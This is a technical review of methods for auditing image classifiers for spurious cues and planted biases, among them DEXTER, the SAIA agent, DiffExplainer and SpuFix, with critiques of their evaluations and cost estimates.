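The raters were 100 Mechanical Turk workers, who each saw all four reports. The question they answered included the correct answer. For the skewed classifier's younger class, they read that the training data had too many men and judged whether the description accurately identified the gender bias. For the balanced classifier, they read that the numbers of men and women were equal and judged whether the description identified the absence of bias.

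A rater who knows about the men will find them at the end of the list and may well give a 4. The rating therefore measures whether a report is compatible with the right answer, not whether a reader would infer the answer from it. Adebayo's study of unsuspected signals suggests that the difference matters, since its participants rejected a spurious classifier only when they knew about such signals and had concept scores. Carnemolla's group could have shown raters the reports without the explanation and asked which attribute, if any, was skewed. They could also have shown the balanced classifier's report as if it described the skewed one. If that also got a 4, the scale would be too lenient to be useful.

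The raters also worked quickly, taking 10.32 minutes on average to judge 15 generated images and four reports and write their reasons, or about 33 seconds per item. They earned $0.50, about $2.90 an hour, compared with about $8 in Singla and Feizi's study.

GPT-4 received the same instructions as the human raters, including the answer. The paper reports a statistical test showing that GPT-4's ratings and the human ones are equivalent to within half a point. However, the gaps for the individual reports are 0.09, 0.53, 0.91 and 0.31 points, in the order of the table, so two of the four exceed half a point. GPT-4 also gave its highest score to the balanced classifier's younger class, which people ranked almost last.

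To compute the similarity score, the researchers captioned training photographs, had the same language model write a report from those captions, and compared the two reports as vectors. A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. The scores were 0.85 to 0.92, but the two reports share a class name and a template, and the same model wrote both, so they would be similar even if they disagreed about the bias. The trial lacks a comparison between the reports on the skewed and balanced classifiers. If their similarity also reaches 0.9, the score can't detect a planted bias.

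### Birds and hair

Another way to score a description is to use it to repair the classifier. The usual test cases are Waterbirds and CelebA. Waterbirds is a set of bird pictures in which most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. CelebA has over 200,000 photographs of celebrity faces, in which few of the blond people are men. The skew in CelebA was not deliberate, but it is known because every photograph is labelled for sex and hair colour.

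Ordinary training produces classifiers that are accurate on average but much less accurate on rare combinations of class and spurious feature. On Waterbirds, average accuracy is 97.3%, but accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, called the worst-group accuracy, is 62.6%. On CelebA, average accuracy is 94.9% and worst-group accuracy is 47.7%.

*LADDER* (2024) defines an error slice of a class as a subset of its images that lack some attribute and on which the classifier's error rate is much higher than on the class as a whole. For example, a classifier may detect a collapsed lung partly by the chest tube that doctors insert to treat it, and then do worse on patients without a tube. Similarly, a Waterbirds classifier does worse on waterbirds pictured without water.

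Carnemolla and colleagues built a new classifier using the words from DEXTER's search, such as "woods" for landbirds, "sea" for waterbirds, and "person" and "head" for blond hair.

1. CLIP's text encoder converts the $k = 4$ words of class $c$ into vectors $t_{c1}, \dots, t_{c4}$, and the procedure averages them:

$$\bar t_c = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} t_{ci}.$$

2. CLIP's image encoder converts every training photograph into a vector, which the procedure compares with the average of each class.
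3. Each photograph joins a group according to its label and the closer word list. A picture labelled "waterbird" that is closer to "woods" and "jungle" than to "sea" and "lake" goes into the group of waterbirds on land.
4. A new classifier trains on these groups with distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). Ordinary training minimises the average error over all photographs, so it can neglect a small group. DRO minimises the error of whichever group is currently doing worst. With $\theta$ for the classifier's parameters, $g$ for a group and $\ell_\theta$ for the loss on one photograph, it looks for

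$$\min_\theta \max_g \frac{1}{|g|}\sum_{(x,y)\in g}\ell_\theta(x,y).$$

Only DEXTER's word search works without data. Steps 2 to 4 need the training photographs and their class labels, although the paper's results table lists DEXTER as the only method that uses no data. For hair, the researchers had words only for the blond class, so the grouping can't compare two lists of words. It presumably uses a cutoff on similarity to the one list.

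The table gives the accuracies in percent. CNC infers the groups without using words. B2T takes its keywords from captions of misclassified photographs and uses the same DRO training as DEXTER.

| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.6 | 97.3 | 47.7 | 94.9 |
| CNC | 88.5 | 90.9 | 88.8 | 89.9 |
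| DRO with the true groups | 89.9 | 91.5 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
| B2T | 90.7 | 92.1 | 90.4 | 93.2 |
| *LADDER* | 92.4 | 93.1 | 89.2 | 89.8 |
| DEXTER | 90.5 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 91.7 |

DEXTER raises worst-group accuracy by about 28 points on Waterbirds and 44 on CelebA. It finds its words without using any photographs, yet they do about as well as the keywords that B2T extracts from real mistakes. On Waterbirds the two are 0.2 points apart, which is within the variation between runs. On CelebA, DEXTER is 0.9 points ahead on the worst group and 1.5 behind on average.

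However, most of the gain comes from the retraining. CNC produces no words and still gets within two or three points of DEXTER. Both DEXTER and B2T beat retraining on the true groups on both datasets, though that should be the upper limit for methods that have to guess the groups. Kim and colleagues suggest that the official group labels contain errors. Random variation could also explain it, since the results with the true groups vary by about 1.3 to 1.5 points. Either way, the test can't separate a good word list from a slightly better one. DEXTER's words sorted the waterbirds with an F1 score of only 0.76, yet the retrained classifier did as well as one trained on the true groups.

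The figures also come from different experiments. Kim's group took the results for ordinary training, CNC and DRO with the true groups from the paper that introduced CNC, and the DEXTER paper lists the same numbers. A one-point difference between rows may therefore come from different training set-ups.

A test without retraining shows more clearly that the choice of words matters. Kim's group used CLIP itself as the classifier, added group words to the class names, as in "a photo of a waterbird in the forest", and measured worst-group accuracy.

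| Words added to the class name | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3 | 76.2 |
| Official group names, such as "water" | 53.7 | 76.7 |
| B2T keywords that fit the mistakes better | 61.7 | 80.0 |
| B2T keywords that fit the correct pictures better | 45.4 | 72.9 |

On Waterbirds, good and bad keywords differ by about 16 points. It would be interesting to test DEXTER's words the same way, since "person" and "head" probably help little with blond hair.

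Kim's group also ran B2T again on the classifiers retrained with DRO. The keyword "man" no longer appeared for blond hair, and the score of "seagull" for landbirds fell from 3.10 to 1.85. But the score of "forest" for waterbirds fell only from 2.27 to 1.97, so the remaining mistakes were still mostly in forests. A worst-group accuracy of about 90% would not reveal this, so an auditor who has repaired a classifier should search for cues again.

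Another weakness of Waterbirds and CelebA as test cases is that researchers in the field already know their biases. A researcher can therefore choose how many words to keep, or how long to run the search, by checking which setting gives the expected words, such as "woods" and "sea". A fairer trial needs many biases of different kinds.

### An agent that revises its own hypotheses

Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, built 130 models with known biases, which together rely on 18 kinds of attribute. They used these models to test SAIA, a language model agent that runs its own experiments by writing and executing code.

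Each model combines two existing networks. An object detector $O_t$ gives a score for the target object $t$, say a bird, and a second network checks whether the picture has the attribute, say a beach. The combined score for picture $x$ is

$$C(x) = \begin{cases} \text{a low random score} & \text{if the detector finds no bird,}\\ O_t(x) & \text{if there is a bird on a beach,}\\ (1-\alpha)\,O_t(x) & \text{if there is a bird somewhere else.}\end{cases}$$

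The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the bias. With $\alpha = 0.9$, a bird that scores 0.80 on a beach scores only 0.08 in a city, and with $\alpha = 0.5$ it scores 0.40. (Li's group describes $\alpha$ as the multiplier itself, but also says that higher values mean stronger reliance, which works only if the multiplier is $1-\alpha$.)

The 18 kinds are five colours, two materials, six settings, the state of the object (such as an open umbrella), and whether the person in the picture is male, female, young or old. Some models reverse the familiar association. One apron detector responds more strongly when the person is a woman, and another when the person is a man. An agent that only repeats stereotypes would get the second one wrong.

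The first line of the formula keeps the score low whenever there is no bird, so no attribute can trigger the class by itself. None of the 130 models therefore has a harmful spurious feature like the feeder that gets the label "hummingbird" without a bird. The benchmark tests only whether a method finds attributes that strengthen the response to an object that is present, which limits what it can show about audits like those of ImageNet.

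The agent itself works in rounds.

1. *Experiment.* The language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes scripts that can score a picture with the audited model, fetch the 15 ImageNet photographs with the highest scores, generate or edit pictures, and summarise what several pictures have in common. It proposes hypotheses, tests them and settles on one.
2. *Check.* A separate instance of the language model reads this conclusion and writes ten prompts for pictures that should score high and ten for pictures that should score low. All 20 include the target object. An image generator draws them and the audited model scores them.
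3. *Revise.* If the average scores of the two sets aren't far enough apart, the agent studies the pictures that went against its prediction and begins another round.

In one run, the agent first concluded that a teddy-bear detector preferred educational settings. The check showed that the highest scores went to pictures of a child playing with the bear, so the agent narrowed its hypothesis to that. Li's group allowed ten rounds, but most runs ended after two to four. Ten rounds cost about $3 in language-model fees, and each round takes 10 to 20 minutes.

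DEXTER has no equivalent of the second and third steps. Its report is final once the language model writes it. Carnemolla's group later ran a cue test, which evaluates the report but does not change it.

### How well the agent did

Li and colleagues scored the descriptions in two ways. For the predictiveness score, they generated ten pictures that should score high if the description is right and ten that should score low, then counted how many the audited model scored as predicted. A description that predicts 17 of the 20 correctly gets 0.85, and guessing gets about 0.5. They compared the agent with three alternatives: a description based only on the top-scoring photographs, an agent that experiments but doesn't check its conclusion, and the best of ten such agents.

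The agent's average predictiveness rose over the rounds and ended above all three, approaching the score of a correct description. Predictiveness was lower for the weaker bias and for the reversed stereotypes, where the language model's prior associations probably interfered.

This result is somewhat circular, because the agent keeps revising until it does well on an internal check that is nearly the same procedure as the predictiveness score. The comparison with the best of ten agents is reassuring, since Li's group picked that agent by its predictiveness score and it still did worse.

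The second score avoids the circularity. GPT-4 chose which of two descriptions, one from the agent and one from an alternative, was closer to the true description. With the strong bias, it preferred the agent's description in about 60% of comparisons with each alternative, where 50% would mean no difference. That is a much smaller advantage than the predictiveness curves suggest. The most useful number would be the share of the 130 models for which the agent named the right attribute, but neither score measures this.

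In a smaller trial, Li's group built ten extra models with two attributes each. Five require both attributes, such as a bench that is wooden and on a beach, and five accept either one. For each group of five, the table shows in how many models the agent and the version without the check each found both attributes, one, or none.

| | Both | One | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both attributes, with check | 4 | 1 | 0 |
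| Needs both attributes, without check | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Accepts either attribute, with check | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Accepts either attribute, without check | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The check makes a large difference when the model needs both attributes. If the agent has found only "wooden", some of the wooden benches it generates will be in parks and score low, which shows that something is missing. When either attribute is enough, all the wooden benches score high, so the agent sees no sign of a second attribute. Many ImageNet classes, such as "dog sled", probably work this way, and a method that stops at the first explanation will miss their other triggers.

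For the classifier biased toward benches that are wooden or on a beach, the agent concluded that it prefers traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings. Such benches are often wooden, so the description probably predicts many scores correctly even though it names neither attribute. A description that predicts scores well may therefore still lead a developer to fix the wrong thing.

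Two more features of the trial make it easier than a real audit. The agent's instructions describe its task as revealing biases, list the usual types, and give two examples: a preference for white dogs and one for surfboards at the beach. White objects and beach settings are among the 18 kinds of bias in the benchmark. Also, all 130 models have a planted bias, so the trial can't show how often the agent would report a bias in a model that has none. DEXTER's test on a single balanced face classifier is better evidence on that point than the benchmark.

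The planted attributes are also easy to describe, because the second network in most of the models recognises its attribute from a written phrase such as "a red bus", but a real classifier can rely on a texture that has no name.

### When the image generator misbehaves

Li's group also planted faults in the image generator, which bears on whether an auditor can trust cues from generated pictures.

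In the first experiment, the generator received empty text in place of half of the agent's prompts, so it produced unrelated images. The agent detected the problem in 80% of the corrupted trials, and either ignored the wrong images or changed its approach.

In the second trial, the audited model was a tie detector biased towards men. Whenever the agent asked for "a person", the researchers changed the words to "a man" in 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of cases, and to "a woman" in the rest. The agent found the bias at every setting, but it needed more rounds when the generator drew mostly men. If every picture of a tie also shows a man, the agent cannot tell from those pictures which of the two the detector is responding to. The same problem arose without the substitutions, because the generator nearly always drew a man when asked for a person wearing a tie.

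This is the problem of the huskies that always appear with snow. When the generator didn't follow a prompt, the agent usually got around the problem by editing one of the high-scoring photographs. DEXTER works without photographs, so it can't do this, but an auditor who has a few could add the step.

### From planted biases to real models

Li and colleagues also ran the agent on two unmodified models, CLIP and YOLOv8, an object detector trained for self-driving cars. The agent reported that CLIP recognises teachers by the classroom and scientists by a traditional laboratory, and that YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians and responds more strongly to bikers seen from behind or at a 45-degree angle.

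Nobody knows the right answer for these models, so the researchers collected photographs with and without each reported attribute and compared the average scores.

| Object | Generated pictures, with / without | Photographs, with / without |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher (CLIP) | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| Scientist (CLIP) | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| Wine glass (CLIP) | 0.27 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.20 |
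| Biker (YOLOv8) | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
| Pedestrian (YOLOv8) | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

All five differences go in the expected direction, but their sizes change a lot between generated pictures and photographs. For the wine glass, the gap shrinks from 0.06 to 0.01, which may not be a real difference. For pedestrians, it doubles from 0.21 to 0.42. Some of that could be because people away from a crosswalk may also be further from the camera or partly hidden. Editing the crosswalk out of a photograph would test this, and the test would be worth doing because a car that detects people mainly at crosswalks is dangerous everywhere else.

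## Manual and automatic inspection compared

No one has a definitive list of ImageNet's spurious features, because they were not added deliberately, so human labels are the closest substitute. Pennisi and colleagues counted how often DiffExplainer's segmentation test gave a neural feature the same label as the crowd workers had in Salient ImageNet. The test checks whether the class object fills enough of the generated pictures.

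### Agreement with the crowd workers

The comparison covers 15 classes for each possible number of spurious features among a class's top five, from none to all five. This gives 90 classes and 450 features, half of which the workers judged spurious. In ImageNet as a whole, the share is about one in eight.

| Classes | Number of classes | Number of features | Agreement with the workers |
|---|---|---|---|
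| All five features core | 15 | 75 | Above 80% for animate classes, "high" for inanimate ones |
| All five features spurious | 15 | 75 | Above 80% for animate classes, "high" for inanimate ones |
| Mixed | 60 | 300 | About 50% |

In the mixed classes, half of the features are spurious. Marking a random share $q$ of the features spurious, without looking at the images, would on average agree with the workers on $0.5q + 0.5(1-q) = 0.5$ of them for any $q$. So the test did no better than guessing in two thirds of the classes. With 300 features, the standard error of the agreement rate is about 3 percentage points.

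The other two groups need a different comparison. A rule that marked every feature core would agree with the workers on every feature in the all-core classes and on none in the all-spurious classes, so agreement above 80% in both groups means the test can tell the two kinds of class apart. If the inanimate classes did equally well, agreement over all 450 features would be about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

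In the mixed class "marmot", the pictures for all five features matched the workers' labels, but Pennisi's group presented that class as an example of agreement. If the verdicts in the 60 mixed classes were coin flips, all five would still match in about two of those classes (1 in 32). This one example is therefore weak evidence that the test can separate features within a class.

### Why the test fails on mixed classes

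Pennisi and colleagues blame the workers' labels, arguing that heatmaps and feature attacks may have misled the workers about what a feature responds to. This is plausible for some features, such as the nearly identical "groom" features that the workers labelled differently.

But the labels would have to be extremely bad to explain the whole result. Write $a$ for the share of features that the test gets right and $h$ for the share that the workers get right. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on a share of

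$$a\,h + (1-a)(1-h).$$

With $a = 0.8$, as in the other classes, agreement falls to 50% only if $h$ is 0.5, which means the workers were guessing too. If they had been right 80% of the time, agreement would have been 68%, about six standard errors above the reported figure.

A better version of the argument is that mixed classes collect labelling mistakes, because one mistake by the workers makes a class with no spurious features mixed. But even if every class with one spurious label arose this way, four of its five labels would still be right, and the expected agreement would again be 68%.

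The formula assumes that the test works as well on mixed classes as on the others, but there is good reason to doubt this. Each of DiffExplainer's searches maximises the sum of the class's log-probability and the response of one feature, so all five searches for a class share the first term. If that term brings the object into the pictures, it does so for all five features, and the test will mark them all core. The test may then detect whether the class as a whole shows its object but fail to distinguish between the features.

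Pennisi's group included the class term because the test would otherwise mark core features as spurious whenever the images showed some other class. Even with this term, they expected the images for spurious features not to show the object, because a spurious feature is by definition enough to make the classifier predict the class.

That definition fits harmful spurious features, but the workers' definition also covers patterns that can't trigger the class by themselves. Suppose a bird class has a feature for twigs, but twigs alone don't trigger the label. The search will probably produce an image of a bird on a twig, since that raises both terms. The test then detects the bird and marks the feature core, while the workers marked it spurious, and each label is correct under its own definition.

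We can estimate the score of a test that judges only whole classes. We assume that it gives all five features of a class the same label, and that its chance of choosing "spurious" rises linearly from 20% for classes with no spurious features to 80% for classes with five. It would agree with the workers on 61% of features in classes with one or four spurious features and 51% in classes with two or three, an average of 56%. This is much closer to the reported 50% than the 68% above is, so I think the objective is the more likely explanation, although poor labels may contribute.

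Three checks would help to decide between them:

- *Compare verdicts within each class.* If the test nearly always gives all five features of a mixed class the same label, it isn't separating them. This needs no new pictures.
- *Leave out the feature term.* Run the search five times per class with only the class term and different starting noise, then apply the same test. If agreement with the workers stays the same, the feature term adds nothing.
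- *Judge the disputed features again.* About 150 features in the mixed classes are in dispute. New judges could apply the workers' definition with better evidence, such as many more photographs per feature. If heatmaps misled the workers, the new judges should side with DiffExplainer on most of these features.

The balanced sample also makes the test look more useful than it would be in a full audit. Of the 5,000 pairs of class and feature in Salient ImageNet, 630 are spurious, so a rule that marks every feature as core agrees with the workers 87% of the time. If the test were right on 80% of both the spurious and the core features, it would flag 504 spurious features and 874 core ones, so 37% of its flags would be correct.

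We shouldn't expect any method to reach 100% agreement, because people disagree with each other too. The crowd study reports a spurious feature for only 54 of the 100 classes in Spurious ImageNet, and Neuhaus and colleagues note that it may not be the same feature they found. The crowd found spurious features in 36% of all classes, so 54% is better than chance but far from full agreement. When a program and the crowd disagree about a feature, either could be wrong.

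### What the two user studies measured

Pennisi and colleagues also showed their 100 computer science students photographs in which the region a feature responds to was marked, and asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how strongly an explanation image resembled that region. DiffExplainer's images averaged 3.08 and those from feature attacks averaged 2.40. The gap is about ten standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

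However, the score of 3.08 is only about the middle of the scale. The study also treats the marked region as correct, although the same paper argues that these heatmaps mislead people. If the heatmap covers a cougar and some wires, a picture of a cougar will get a good rating even when the feature responds to the wires.

In their other task, the students described what the pictures for each feature showed, which came closer to a test of spurious features. Their most common answer was context for all-spurious classes and the whole object for all-core classes. This fits the workers' labels, but it compares only the two extreme groups, which the segmentation test could already separate. Repeating the task on mixed classes would show whether people can use the pictures to tell one feature from another.

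In the DEXTER study, 100 crowd workers each judged 15 pictures, picking one of eight answers for each. They favoured DEXTER's pictures on meaning and context and DiffExplainer's on appearance. Carnemolla and colleagues report a chi-square of 15.36 (p = 0.032). With 1,500 answers, this corresponds to an association of about 0.10 between method and answer, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (the method fully determines the answer), so the preference is weak. The test also assumes that each worker's 15 answers are independent, which they probably aren't, so the evidence is weaker than a p-value of 0.032 would normally indicate.

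Ratings like these show whether a picture looks like the marked region, which matters because people can't use an explanation they don't recognise. But neither study asked participants to decide whether the feature was spurious in a class where they could get it wrong, or to name a cue they hadn't been told about. A picture can closely resemble the marked region without helping the viewer do either task.

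A better study would give people and programs the same classifiers and count correct answers. The 2025 benchmark by Li and colleagues has 130 models with known attributes, but they compared their agent only with other automatic methods. In DEXTER's trials, people rated the program's output but did not do the audit. Adding a human group to the benchmark would take one person about 22 hours at ten minutes per model. If people named the right attribute in 70% of the models and a program in 50%, the gap would be more than three standard errors, so 130 models would be enough to detect it. The study would also need some classifiers with no planted attribute, and some with an attribute that triggers the class by itself, since the benchmark has neither.

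Carnemolla and colleagues publish DEXTER's reports on their 30 test classes, each with a verdict of biased or not biased. Comparing these verdicts with the workers' labels would take a few minutes, but the paper doesn't include a count of how often they agree.

### What an audit of 1,000 classes costs

The expert labeller in the study by Neuhaus and colleagues would need about 13 hours to cover all of ImageNet at the same pace. DEXTER's prompt search takes ten minutes per class, or 167 hours in total, and generating pictures and writing the reports adds about four hours. We have to convert expert time and machine time into money to compare them.

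DEXTER ran on three H100s, which are Nvidia data-centre processors. The paper doesn't specify whether each class used one or all three. The search handles one picture at a time, so one processor is probably enough for a class. Three classes could then run side by side, and the job would take about 56 hours. If a class needs all three, the job would take a week and about 500 processor-hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 per processor-hour, the job costs about $500 in the first case and $1,500 in the second. The expert's 13 hours cost $1,300 at an assumed $100 an hour, which is in the same range.

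The ten-minute figure is also uncertain because the paper gives only one running time, although it uses 1,000 search steps for word lists, 2,000 for neural features and up to 5,000 for reports. Each search finds only one trigger. At ten minutes each, four runs per class, each excluding the words from earlier runs, would take 667 hours.

**Work beyond labelling.** Manual inspection also requires generating the images that the labeller looks at. Neuhaus and colleagues generated 128 images per class with 200 steps each, or 25.6 million steps for ImageNet, which takes about seven hours on one processor at an assumed 1,000 steps per second. They also needed a robust network, which already exists for ImageNet. For another list of classes, the auditor would have to train one, and this can take several times as much computation as ordinary training because every training step first has to search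 for harmful pixel changes. A second person also has to review the findings.

Crowd workers need much more time than an expert. Singla and colleagues needed five answers for each of 5,000 pairs of class and feature. At about 45 seconds per answer, this is 312 hours of paid work. They needed another 25,000 answers to check whether each feature means the same thing across many photographs.

Someone has to read the reports that automatic inspection produces. At a minute each, 1,000 reports take about 17 hours, which is longer than the expert needed to inspect the features directly. The automatic method therefore saves labour only if it can rule out spurious features in most classes without a person reading those reports, and it isn't yet reliable enough for that.

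False alarms also use up time, because rejecting a false cue takes as long as confirming a real one. A person needs about 27 minutes to check the generated pictures in a test that crosses object and cue, so the 874 false flags in the calculation above would take nearly 400 hours. A quick automatic screen should come first, so that people check only the cues that pass it.

### Reusing the results on another classifier

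An auditor who has labelled the features of one network can use the labels on others. Neuhaus and colleagues show how to do this for SpuFix, their method of deleting the positive contribution of a spurious component. Let $\alpha(x)$ be the contribution of the feeder component to "hummingbird" in the robust network. Let $\tilde d(x)$ be the list of another network's contributions to the same class on picture $x$, minus their class average. The matching direction in the second network is

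$$b = \frac{\sum_x \tilde d(x)\,\alpha(x)}{\big\lVert \sum_x \tilde d(x)\,\alpha(x) \big\rVert},$$

where the sum runs over the training images of the class. Pictures with a strong feeder component count most, so $b$ points towards whatever the second network does differently when there is a feeder. Among all directions of length 1, it is the one along which the second network's contributions vary most closely with $\alpha$. SpuFix then deletes the positive contribution along $b$.

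The method requires no new labels or retraining. On Spurious ImageNet, it raised the mean AUC of a ResNet-101 from 0.748 to 0.795 and that of VOLO-D5 from 0.882 to 0.907, without changing ImageNet accuracy. The gains are modest, but they show that cues found in one network also exist in others with very different designs.

Singla and Feizi also used their labels to test an ordinary ResNet-50. They added noise to the regions that their robust network's features had marked and measured how much accuracy the ResNet-50 lost. For "drake", the male duck, the ResNet-50 was right on 95.4% of images. Noise on any one spurious region, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while noise on a core region, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6. Singla and colleagues later used one set of labels to evaluate 42 pretrained models.

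Old labels can only test a new classifier for cues that somebody has already found. DEXTER has to run again for every classifier, which takes another 167 hours each time, but it can find cues that only the new classifier uses.

| | People inspecting features | Generating and describing images |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | Needed, with class labels | Not needed for the search, but needed to retrain the classifier |
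| Labour for 1,000 classes | 13 expert hours plus a review, or over 300 hours of crowd work | About 17 hours to read the reports, plus checking the cues |
| Computing for 1,000 classes | Roughly 7 processor-hours if a robust network exists | About 170 to 500 processor-hours |
| Finds | Patterns shared by the photographs that activate a feature most, even if they have no name | Cues that trigger the class in the audited classifier itself |
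| Misses | Features outside the top five or ten, signals with no location, and cues the robust network doesn't use | Weaker triggers, cues the generator can't draw, and details the captioner leaves out |
| Repeatability across models | Labels carry over, but test only known cues | Needs a new search, which can find new cues |
| Who decides what is spurious | A majority of five workers, or two researchers | A pixel threshold in DiffExplainer, a language model in DEXTER |

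### Dividing the work for ten classes

If a classifier sorts chest X-rays into ten diagnoses, a radiologist who spends two minutes on each of ten features per class can inspect them all in three hours and 20 minutes. That labour matters less than the risk that a missed cue could harm patients, so the time is worth spending even if an automatic method could save most of it.

The radiologist should write the list of expected concepts and judge every feature, because only someone with medical training can decide, for example, whether a chest tube is acceptable evidence for a collapsed lung. A language model's general idea of a diagnosis isn't a good substitute for the radiologist's judgment.

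A program can still prepare the material by sorting the scans by each feature's response, drawing the heatmaps and counting how often a suspected cue appears in each class. It should also use the patients' records to compare accuracy across hospitals, scanners, sexes and age groups, because heatmaps may not reveal that a classifier relies on a patient's sex. If no robust network is available for these scans, the radiologist can look at the scans that most activate the deployed classifier's own features, although the heatmaps will be less clear.

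Generated images should only supplement other checks, because if Stable Diffusion can't draw a hospital tag, a search that finds none doesn't show that the classifier ignores tags. A generator trained on the same hospitals' scans could draw them. A search over ten classes takes under two hours, so it can easily be repeated many times. A radiologist should look at the pictures directly, since a general captioning model may describe them badly.

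### Dividing the work for a thousand classes

A person can't investigate all 1,000 classes of a general classifier, so the program is mainly useful for choosing which ones the person should inspect. It can draft the expected concepts, run several searches per class, count the pictures without the object, and test the reported cues against a plain prompt, correcting for the number of tests. It can then rank the classes by the strength of the evidence.

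A person should correct the drafts before seeing any results. They should also look at ten generated pictures per class, which is much faster than reading the reports. For the top-ranked classes, they should then check the cue on real photographs, where a mistake by the generator would show.

The classes that the program cleared also need checking. Suppose it clears 700 classes and an expert inspects a random 50 of them by hand, which takes about 38 minutes at 45 seconds each. If the expert finds spurious features in five, the program missed a problem in about 10% of the classes it cleared, with a 95% interval from 3% to 22%, or about 20 to 150 classes. If that's too many, the expert can inspect all 700 in under nine hours.

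If the classifier uses ImageNet's classes, the auditor should begin with the existing labels. The auditor can use the photographs in Spurious ImageNet to test the classifier on 100 known spurious features without any new labelling, then concentrate the more demanding searches on classes where people have found none so far.
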